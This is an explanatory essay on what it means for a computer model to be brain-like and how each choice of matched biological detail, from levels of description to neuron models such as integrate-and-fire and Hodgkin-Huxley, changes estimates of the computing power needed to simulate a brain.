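# Brain-likeness as a requirement for simulations: which features must match, and what each costs in computing power

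## What a brain-likeness requirement is

A brain-likeness requirement is a condition that a computer model must do a task using inner workings that resemble a brain's in stated respects. Such conditions come up when researchers estimate how much computing power a simulation of the human brain would need. Scientists and forecasters have published these estimates for decades, often to predict when computers might match human abilities.

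Two people can agree on every fact about the brain and still differ a thousandfold over how much computing power a simulation of it needs. Suppose both accept that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which its cells signal to one another, and that a signal reaches each synapse about once a second. One person wants a model that reproduces the effect of each signal. At one arithmetic operation per signal, that takes 100 trillion operations a second. The other wants the model to track every synapse continuously, which on a digital computer means recalculating each one's state at short intervals. At one operation per synapse per millisecond, that takes a thousand times as many operations. More measurements of brains would not by themselves end this disagreement, because the two people want the model to resemble the brain in different ways.

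People who publish figures for the brain's computing power seldom say which requirement they are assuming. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had expected to find an agreed understanding of what the brain's computing power means, but came to think it much more likely that there were several different ideas, which people switch between without noticing.

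The verb "simulate" covers two aims, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names separately. A "simulation" matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. An "emulation" produces the same outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The definition of emulation therefore includes a brain-likeness requirement, while this narrow definition of simulation does not.

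News coverage rarely distinguishes between matching the brain's size and matching its wiring or cells. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, a team showed that it could scale up a network of spiking units on the supercomputer JUPITER to match the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A model can match those numbers and still have the wrong wiring, or units much simpler than real cells. Whether it then counts as brain-like depends on which features the requirement includes.

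### The biology in brief

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. The axon branches at its far end, and each branch usually meets a dendrite of another neuron at a synapse, where a very thin gap separates the two cells.

Ions (charged atoms) are more concentrated on one side of a neuron's outer membrane than on the other, which produces a voltage called the membrane potential. At rest it is around −70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise it to about −55 millivolts, a set of ion channels (proteins that let particular ions through) opens and the voltage rises sharply, producing a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse that travels down the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of neurotransmitter, molecules that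 cross the gap to the next neuron and raise or lower its membrane potential. Modellers often represent the expected size of this change as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are part of how the brain learns.

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and many estimates of the brain's computing power start by counting these events. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which others through synapses. Having this map is not enough to know the synapses' weights.

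Neurons also release slower chemical signals, and some pass current directly to their neighbours. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of the non-neuronal cells send signals too.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains show only that the average for men is probably between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. Lent, whose group had studied the five women, replied to the criticisms of sample size and defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Counts for parts of the brain are no more certain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain*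 gives 16 billion neurons for the cortex, but the studies it lists range from about 7 to 32 billion.

This disagreement hardly matters for estimates of computing power. The top of Goriely's range, 99 billion neurons, is only 1.6 times the bottom, 61 billion. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten. Most estimates that Carlsmith saw put the average between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total between 1e14 and 1e15. (1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion.) Both uncertainties are far smaller than the thousandfold gap between the two people above, who agreed on the counts.

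### FLOP/s, and running versus training

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s. The supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4e17 FLOP/s.

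A brain-likeness requirement is one way to specify what matters about neurons, so that we can ask how many operations would be enough for a computer to reproduce it. This doesn't assume that neurons themselves do arithmetic.

A simulation also needs memory and communication between processors, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that storing the synaptic weights of his brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, which he didn't have, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues now regard memory and the links between processors, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate and counts only the arithmetic. This keeps the problem manageable, but his figures alone can't be used to determine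 which actual machine would be sufficient.

A figure in FLOP/s measures the computing power needed to run a model that already exists. Producing the model by machine learning takes far more computation, because training consists largely of running the model over and over while adjusting it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, played nearly five million games against itself in training. A computer fast enough to run a model with human abilities could therefore exist long before anyone can make the model.

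### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

Carlsmith's target is what he calls a task-functional model, a computational model that performs tasks as well as a generic human brain. Only the relation between the model's inputs and outputs counts, not its inner workings. One of his sample tasks is to read a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average peer reviewer's. He sets aside whether such a model would be conscious.

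He explains the difference between this target and "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" with an analogy. Suppose the only bridge across a river is made of steel, and someone wants to know whether they have enough bricks to build another. By working out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, they might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough. They would not learn the smallest number that would do, since a cleverer design might need fewer. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to has no answer until they specify whether the brick bridge must only carry the same traffic or must also have a matching part for every girder.

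Carlsmith distinguishes four things people could mean by the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s. The simplest to define is the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any means. This minimum is hard to estimate because it depends on how efficient the best possible algorithms are, and the brain is only one example of a system that does these tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the work, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the amount of computation the brain uses is a better guide to the minimum than the bridge analogy suggests, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

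Someone might instead mean the FLOP/s needed to do the tasks in a brain-like way. This definition largely excludes unknown super-efficient algorithms and makes findings about real neurons directly relevant. It may also indicate what engineers could achieve, since evolution produced a brain. But someone who only wants to know when AI will match human abilities has no reason to care whether the AI is brain-like.

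Carlsmith uses "findability" for a restriction on where the system comes from. Under this restriction, the goal is to estimate the FLOP/s of a system that a particular search or engineering process could produce, such as a training procedure like those in use today or an imagined rerun of evolution. He thinks the most useful version for forecasting is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems of this ability will use. Estimating that requires knowing which research programmes lead to which abilities, which can't be learned from counting synapses.

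The last group of meanings treats the brain as a computer with a rated speed. One could ask how many operations per second it performs, but ion channels open and close far more often than spikes reach synapses, and "operation" could refer to either. Carlsmith finds it more promising to ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for any useful task that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get the brain to do. But it is hard to say which changes to a brain would count as programming it rather than rebuilding it.

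He also tests each of these measures on a V100, a chip whose capacity is known to be 1e14 FLOP/s. A good measure should give that figure, and the "any programmable task" measure does. Likeness requirements tend to fail, because a model that reproduced every transistor on the chip would need far more than 1e14 FLOP/s, and one that copied only the chip's general layout might need less. I think this is an important limit on any conclusion drawn from such requirements.

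A FLOP/s figure based on a brain-likeness requirement is an estimate of the computing power needed to run a particular kind of model, not of the brain's own speed.

### Four features, and why these four

"Reasonably brain-like" is too vague a requirement for estimating computing power, so the natural remedy is to specify which features must match. In Carlsmith's example, the model must have neuron-like units, a brain-like connectome, communication by binary spikes, and average firing rates (spikes per second) like the brain's. It need not include individual ion channels, protein dynamics, or fluctuations in membrane potential. Carlsmith asks of his own list, "why these and not others?" and says that without a principled answer, the choice seems arbitrary.

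The list also omits membrane potential. A real neuron spikes when this voltage reaches a threshold, so a unit that has to spike at the right moments will normally need some stand-in for it. The list also leaves open how closely each feature must match. A connectome could be brain-like because each unit has about the right number of connections, or because it matches one person's wiring synapse by synapse. Similarly, a simulation could match average firing rates but get the timing of every spike wrong.

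Which biological features a simulation must keep depends on what it is for. A model for developing drugs may need ion channels that a model for solving mathematics problems can do without. Zanichelli and colleagues roughly favour keeping the necessary features and dropping the rest, but regard which details are necessary as an unresolved question that modelling and experiment will have to answer. A brain-likeness requirement adds something beyond task performance only if it excludes some models that perform well. If features count as necessary only when removing them worsens performance, the requirement may exclude none of these models, and an engineer could replace all of the brain's methods with better ones. Carlsmith's illustration is a model that divides its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, but within each hemisphere does everything in the most efficient and least brain-like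 way available.

A researcher can remove one feature from a brain-like model, keep the rest fixed, and see what the model can no longer do. If it loses an ability, the feature matters in a system that otherwise resembles a brain. That is a reason to put the feature on the list of requirements, though it doesn't show that every capable system needs it.

When Carlsmith assigned probabilities to FLOP/s estimates, he used a looser condition than the one in his own example. The model must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, and these must play roughly the same part in performing tasks as the originals do. The condition includes nothing about spikes or firing rates, and he concedes that it is arbitrary and vague. His median estimate for such a model was about 1e15 FLOP/s.

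The next sections test the four features in turn, then the learning processes and chemical signals that the list omits. They begin with the level of description, because "neuron-like" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much of a neuron the model must reproduce.

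## Which level of description a simulation has to match

A neuron-like unit could copy a neuron's spikes, its voltage or every protein in its membrane. If the brain ran a single algorithm, a definite procedure for getting from its inputs to its outputs, that algorithm would determine what to copy. A simulation would have to run the algorithm but could differ from the brain in every other way. Ion channels would matter only if they were part of the procedure, and "the brain's computing power" would naturally mean the FLOP/s needed to run the algorithm.

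### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists often separate an algorithm from its hardware using three levels of analysis associated with the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level is the problem a system solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

Suppose one child works out 27 + 15 by adding the units, carrying a one and adding the tens, while another counts up fifteen from 27. They solve the same problem with different algorithms. An adding machine that carries from wheel to wheel uses the same algorithm as the child who carries, but runs it on very different hardware.

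A task-functional model has to match the brain only at the computational level, while a simulation of every molecule would match it at the implementation level. Under the hoped-for intermediate requirement, a model must use the brain's algorithm but may run it on any hardware. That requirement can settle which features matter only if the brain has exactly one correct description at the algorithmic level.

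### A processor playing Donkey Kong

Even a simple computer chip has several levels of description. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. An engineer asked what algorithm the chip is using while it runs Donkey Kong could answer in terms of its architecture. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses its arithmetic unit to work on numbers held in small stores called registers, and moves on to the next instruction.

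The engineer could also go into more detail. The arithmetic unit contains an adder, which consists of one-bit adders that each produce a sum and a carry. The one-bit adders consist of logic gates such as NAND, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The gates consist of transistors, which switch on and off.

Each of these descriptions is true and gives a procedure with definite states and steps. Marr's distinction applies at every scale. Gates implement the adder's algorithm, but they also follow rules of their own, which transistors implement. So "the 6502's algorithm" could mean any of these procedures, even though people designed the chip and know how it works.

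The level of description greatly affects how much computing power a simulation needs. The simulator that Jonas and Kording used tracks the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors. It generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second and is too slow to play a game for any reasonable length of time. Ordinary emulators, which reproduce the effect of each instruction and ignore the transistors, play the same games at full speed on a home computer.

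Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would reveal how the chip works. Another group had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which gave Jonas and Kording a complete connectome. They simulated the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treated the three games as three behaviours, and analysed the activity as though it came from an animal.

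"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed a chip's transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might destroy a small piece of tissue to see what the animal can no longer do. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest mattered to some games but not others. Even a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed was not specific to that game, because these transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and the result would be unlikely to carry over to other games.

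Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them was directly related to brightness. A wiring analysis sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals was partly successful, as some of the six matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

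None of this revealed the hierarchy of transistors, gates, adders and architecture that electrical engineering students learn. Brains differ from processors in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, and starting up a video game is a poor way to isolate a single function. Their result leaves open whether the brain has a privileged level. But if it does, I doubt these methods would reveal it, since they didn't reveal levels that engineers had built in.

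### The lowest and the highest level

Another option is to simulate the lowest level at which the brain follows an algorithm, so that the simulation leaves out nothing that matters. This rule doesn't identify a definite level. The lowest level might be transistors for the 6502 and ion channels for the brain, but an ion channel is a protein with moving parts. A modeller can write rules for those parts and then for their atoms, so the rule gives no reason to stop at ion channels.

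Simulating the brain's molecules would also take enormous computing power. Among the estimates Carlsmith collected, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimates that a real-time molecular simulation of a human brain would take about 4e29 FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate 1e43 FLOP/s for a simulation that includes the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s. If 1e21 is enough, nearly all of the computation in a molecular simulation would go to chemical detail that isn't needed to match those abilities.

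The opposite rule is to match the highest level, the most abstract algorithm that still produces the brain's behaviour. But one can keep abstracting until only the relation between inputs and outputs is left. Chalmers (1996) makes this argument precise in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is a machine defined by a list of states and a rule that gives the next state and output for each combination of state and input. By a standard theorem, any two such automata that always respond alike both implement a single simpler automaton, which responds the same way.

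In his example, one machine outputs zero whatever its input. A second machine checks whether its input is a prime number, then outputs zero either way. The simplest automaton that both machines implement does no checking. Under the highest-level rule, that only the simplest sufficient automaton matters, the two machines therefore count as the same. Applied to brains, this rule would require a simulation only to produce the right outputs.

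Requiring a simulation to match a little of the brain's architecture rules out very few models. Carlsmith's model that copies only the division of work between the hemispheres follows a correct high-level description of the brain, but it may need hardly more FLOP/s than a model with no brain-likeness requirement. One could also require the brain's division into lobes, then into areas, then into local circuits. The FLOP/s needed would probably rise with these additions, but none stands out as the one that makes a model brain-like.

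Rosa Cao and Chris Eliasmith, two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, both hold that no model of the brain is privileged. People who favour a particular level usually don't claim that it is *the* brain's algorithm, only something weaker. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus seemed to be that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a spiking network, at 1e18 FLOP/s, and a simulation of the cells' metabolism, at 1e25 FLOP/s. The participants were judging how much detail would be enough, and a firm opinion about that is compatible with Cao and Eliasmith's view. Carlsmith also points out that people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

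I think the best reason to privilege one level of description would be that the details below it stop mattering. Digital chips have such a level. A gate treats a range of slightly different voltages as the same 0 or 1, so small errors inside a transistor don't spread. If neurons responded only to whether and when other neurons spike, the level of spikes might be enough for the brain. Jonas and Kording caution that describing a neuron's effects by its spikes is an approximation, because neurotransmitter can spread beyond the synapse and dendrites may do their own computing. Experiments would have to show whether the brain has such a level, and the answer could differ from one part of the brain to another.

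### Matching states and steps

Nick Beckstead, who advised Carlsmith during the investigation, proposed a test in which every state of the program must map onto a state of the brain, and every transition between program states must correspond to a transition between brain states. The test doesn't depend on finding the brain's one algorithm.

This can be written as a formula. Let y be a state of the program and G(y) its state one step later. Let F be the rule that takes any state of the brain to the next one. Let h be the mapping, which assigns a brain state to each program state. The program passes if, for every y,

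h(G(y)) = F(h(y)).

Running the program for one step and then using h to translate the result into a brain state (the left side) must give the same brain state as translating with h first and then letting the brain take a step (the right side).

A toy brain has two neurons, A and B, each of which either fires (1) or stays silent (0) at every step. A fires at the next step if B is silent now, and B fires at the next step if A is firing now. If (a, b) is the current state of A and B, the next state is F(a, b) = (1 − b, a). Starting with both neurons silent, the network goes through (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), then returns to (0,0).

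Suppose a program only counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again at 0. Let h map the network's four states to these numbers in order.

| Program state y | h(y) | Network's next state, F(h(y)) | Program's next state, G(y) | h(G(y)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) |
| 1 | (1,0) | (1,1) | 2 | (1,1) |
| 2 | (1,1) | (0,1) | 3 | (0,1) |
| 3 | (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, so the counter passes, although nothing in it looks like a neuron.

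A program that counts in twos, going 0, 2, 0, 2, fails the test. Suppose the network controls a muscle that responds only at every second step. The muscle would behave identically under either controller, since the network alternates between (0,0) and (1,1) at the steps when the muscle responds. But from state 0 the program goes to 2, which h translates as (1,1), while the network goes from (0,0) to (1,0). No other choice of h would make the program pass, because it returns to its starting state in two steps and the network takes four. The test therefore excludes a program that does the same job by a shortcut, which is what a brain-likeness requirement is meant to do.

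No program will satisfy the equation exactly for a real brain, because voltages vary continuously, computers round their numbers, and neurons behave partly at random. The natural fix is to require only that the two sides be close, or that the program produce each next state about as often as the brain does. Either version requires someone to decide how large a difference to allow.

The retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, yet the neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky told Carlsmith that it is hard to know when to stop refining models of it, because nobody knows whether a given inaccuracy matters. One neural network that Carlsmith describes, for example, predicts the output of salamander retinal cells with a correlation of just over 0.7, while the retina's own reliability is about 0.8.

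It is also unclear which operations count as steps. Suppose a program stores A and B as two separate numbers. A computer needs several instructions to update them, and after the first instruction the stored values may still be (0,0) when the network would already have moved to (1,0). The program fails if every instruction counts as a step, but passes if only a complete update does. The same choice arises for the brain, where a step could be a spike, a millisecond or the opening of a single ion channel. Someone has to choose F before using Beckstead's test to check a program against a level of description.

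### Whether a rock could pass

The mapping h causes a deeper problem. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, and John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990. In Chalmers's account of Putnam's argument, a rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can divide seven minutes of the rock's existence into seven one-minute states. If we let the odd-numbered minutes stand for one state of a machine and the even-numbered minutes for another, the rock implements a machine that alternates between two states.

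The two neurons can be mapped onto the rock in the same way, with the rock's first minute standing for (0,0), its second for (1,0), its third for (1,1), and so on. The rock then mirrors the network for any length of time, and it could mirror a recording of a whole human brain too. If any mapping is allowed, rocks are perfectly brain-like and simulating a brain takes no computing power.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must get the transitions right not only for what actually happened but also for what would have happened under different conditions. If a passing cloud had changed the rock's temperature, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't cover. An implementation must also reproduce every transition in the automaton's rules, including those that don't come up in a particular run.

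Suppose the two-neuron network has an input that, when on, silences A at the next step, and that this input stays off throughout a recording. The simple counter matches the recording at every step. But if the input had come on when the network was at (1,0), the network would have gone to (0,1). The counter has no input, so it would still have gone to 2, which stands for (1,1). With an input i, the formula becomes h(G(y, i)) = F(h(y), i), and it has to hold for every state and every input, whether or not they occur.

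Chalmers himself shows that this reply is not enough. A reliable clock plus a dial that stays wherever someone sets it will implement any automaton without inputs. The counter that passed the test above is such a clock. For automata with inputs, a system that gives the right outputs, has a dial and keeps a record of all its past inputs will implement any automaton with those outputs, so the automaton's inner workings again make no difference. For example, once the machine that always outputs zero has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the prime-number checker.

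His solution is to match parts as well as whole states. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of smaller states. Each item on the list must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. He argues that very few physical systems will meet these conditions for any given complex automaton.

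The counter shows how much stricter this is, because it matches the network as a whole but not neuron by neuron. Suppose it stores its number as two binary digits, running through 00, 01, 10 and 11. Neuron B fires exactly when the left digit is 1. Neuron A fires when the two digits differ, so neither digit represents A by itself. Changing h doesn't help, because each neuron stays on for two steps and off for two, while the right digit changes at every step.

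Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to transitions that never happen. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the series of states the automaton goes through as it runs a program. This dispute is about whether computation can explain the mind, and on that question his position is somewhat persuasive, because it seems odd that a person's present experience could depend on what an idle connection in the brain would have done. For estimates of computing power, though, I think Chalmers is clearly right, because a model that can only reproduce one recorded run doesn't perform the brain's tasks.

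### Causal abstraction in neural networks

Researchers studying artificial neural networks can test such transitions directly, because they can set any value inside a network and see what happens. They call an algorithm a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing the network's internal states has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a widely used method for testing this, which Geiger and colleagues developed.

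In one of their tasks, a network receives two pairs of items. It must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A plausible algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The actual items are lists of numbers, but colours can illustrate the test. If the items are red, red, blue and green, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". The researchers also run the network on red, yellow, blue and green, where neither pair matches. They copy the part of its activity that supposedly records whether the first pair matches, and insert it into the original run. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". The researchers repeat this with many inputs and count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

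They need a mapping to find the relevant part of the activity, which plays the same role as h. Researchers have mostly used linear mappings, which can only form weighted sums of the units' activities. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction like this on the mapping, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few assumptions. The most important is that each layer of the network preserves all the information about the input. The others are that there are only countably many possible inputs, that every layer can give rise to every output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's structure. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself.

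In their experiments with a flexible non-linear mapping, an untrained network with random weights behaved as the algorithm predicted more than 80% of the time. They then tested language models on a task that requires working out who received something in a sentence about two people. The non-linear mapping reached 100% even on untrained models, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only on fully trained models, so they distinguished networks that had learned the task from those that hadn't.

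The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers can find one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe such a mapping as an extreme form of overfitting. But they measured their experimental results on examples they had held back, so the problem isn't purely theoretical. However, for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item, no mapping they tried scored much above 50%. They suspect that their non-linear mapping was too small.

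Restricting h to linear mappings would avoid the trivial results, but it may exclude genuine matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored the sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It also reports that nobody had yet found a language model relying on a non-linear representation of this kind. Neuroscientists also commonly use linear mappings to compare models statistically with brain recordings, and some critics find the mappings too permissive for that purpose while others find them too restrictive.

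Anyone who applies Beckstead's test to a brain therefore has to limit h in advance, based on some view about how brains store information. The simplest limit is to pair each neuron with its own variable in the program, as Chalmers's condition does if the parts are neurons. This rules out the rock and the binary counter, but it doesn't determine whether the variable has to track only the neuron's spikes, its voltage, or the separate voltages in its dendrites.

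## Neuron-like units

A program that gives every neuron its own unit must still specify what each unit does. Carlsmith found that neuroscientists have no agreed answer. They usually pick a model to suit the problem they are working on, and their models range from one line of arithmetic to thousands of coupled equations. For the simpler models, the computing requirements below cover only the step from a neuron's total input to its output. Adding up that input takes extra computation, and the amount depends on how often spikes arrive.

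### From one line of arithmetic to a branching cell

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), common in artificial neural networks, multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output y is a number rather than a spike, and modellers who compare it with biology usually treat it as a firing rate. The unit has no voltage and keeps no trace of earlier inputs. Carlsmith allots it one operation every 10 milliseconds, or 100 FLOP/s per neuron. Networks of these units perform complex tasks, and engineers can to some extent replace the rectification with other non-linear functions. Carlsmith takes this as a hint that the details of how a neuron produces spikes may matter less than the fact that it responds non-linearly, though he grants that real neurons could be doing something very different.

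The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds a voltage V that changes over time:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. Suppose the neuron rests at −70 millivolts, the threshold is −55 millivolts, and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input that would raise the voltage by 10 millivolts never causes a spike, but with an input that would raise it by 20, the voltage reaches the threshold after about 28 milliseconds. If V resets to −70, the unit fires about 36 times a second.

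Izhikevich, whose operation counts Carlsmith relies on, puts the cost of integrate-and-fire models at 5 to 13 operations per simulated millisecond, or roughly 5,000 FLOP/s for the simplest. Under a steady input the unit fires at perfectly even intervals, whereas the most common excitatory neurons of the cortex fire quickly at first and then slow down. Izhikevich's own model reproduces this by adding a second variable, u:

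dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

The squared term makes the voltage v shoot up once it is high enough, which imitates the rise of a spike. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets it to c and adds d to u. The increase in u holds v down and delays the next spike. A modeller can change a, b, c and d to make the unit slow down, fire in bursts or imitate other cell types. The model takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10,000 FLOP/s in Carlsmith's round numbers. It has no ion channels, and u combines whatever processes slow a real neuron down.

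Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of 1952 replaces the reset rule with ion channels:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the greatest ease with which that current can flow, and each E is the voltage at which it changes direction. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, for example, 0.5³ × 0.6 or 7.5% of the sodium channels are letting ions through. Each gate variable follows its own equation, such as

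dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

where α and β are the rates at which gates open and close at voltage V. A rise in voltage quickly opens the m gates, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. The h gates then close and the n gates open, which brings the voltage back down. The program therefore needs no separate rule for producing a spike.

Simulating one neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 120 operations per 0.1 milliseconds, or about 1,000,000 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the brain's abilities takes less than this. The neuroscientist Dong Song told him that the effects of the model's ion channels are highly redundant, so fewer equations could produce the same behaviour. Izhikevich claims that a change of coordinates turns a class of such models into his own two equations. Christiano could not easily think of a function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would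 be a better building block than something simpler.

All of these models treat the neuron as a point. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into pieces and gives each piece j its own voltage:

C_j dV_j/dt = (channel and synaptic currents in piece j) + Σ g_jk(V_k − V_j)

The sum runs over the neighbouring pieces k, and g_jk is how easily current flows between pieces j and k. The theory behind these models comes from Wilfrid Rall. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a point neuron leaves out. When a steady current enters a point neuron without active channels, the voltage reaches 63% of its final value after one time constant. In a very long cable it reaches 84%, because charge also spreads along the cable. Large dendrites therefore change the timing of signals at the cell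 body even if they only conduct current.

A detailed model of this kind can contain thousands of equations. Carlsmith estimates that running one takes 1e13 FLOP/s for a single neuron, though he calls the estimate very loose.

### How well simple models predict real neurons

Many of the tests that Carlsmith collected used neurons in slices of tissue. Researchers injected a fluctuating current into the cell body, recorded the spikes, and checked how many a model predicted. An integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, and 81.6% of the spikes of an interneuron, a cell that signals locally.

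These percentages understate the models' success, because a real neuron doesn't respond identically to the same current each time. One group gave its model two compartments and injected current into both the cell body and the main dendrite of pyramidal cells. The model's spikes coincided with 50% of the real ones, which was 72% of the maximum possible given how much the cells' responses varied.

Retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain, are easier to test because experimenters can control the light that reaches the retina. Markus Meister reported an 80% correlation between a cell's response to a natural movie and the prediction of a model that takes a weighted sum of the light and applies one non-linear function. The correlation between the cell's responses on repeated showings was about 85 to 90%.

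Carlsmith warns that the successes may come from the parts of the nervous system that are easiest to study. Evidence from cortical neurons is also limited because current injected into the cell body bypasses whatever processing the dendrites do, and researchers cannot record or impose the full pattern of signals that a neuron receives at thousands of synapses.

### Dendritic computation

Some dendrites produce their own spikes as well as passing signals along, and one set of recordings in living animals found dendritic spikes five to ten times as often as spikes at the cell body. Shapira and colleagues describe human neurons in which a dendrite responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot compute this function, called "exclusive or".

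Dendrites may not take much computing power to simulate. Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report, suggested that many dendritic effects amount to non-linear functions of the summed input to each branch. Carlsmith illustrates this with a point neuron that has 1,000 inputs. At one operation per addition and ten per non-linear function, it takes 1,010 operations per update. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear function, raises the total only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more such functions than inputs, so the number of operations could rise at most about elevenfold.

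Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, found this persuasive. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, he expects dendrites to add a small constant factor, though he says complicated local interactions could make that estimate wrong. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist, was sceptical. The argument also depends on the program already processing every input at every update. If operations are counted only when a spike arrives, recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply the total a hundredfold or more.

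The best-known evidence that neuron-like units need a lot of computing power comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, which the journal *Neuron* published in 2021. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a multi-compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. They used the size of the smallest network that succeeded as a measure of the neuron's complexity.

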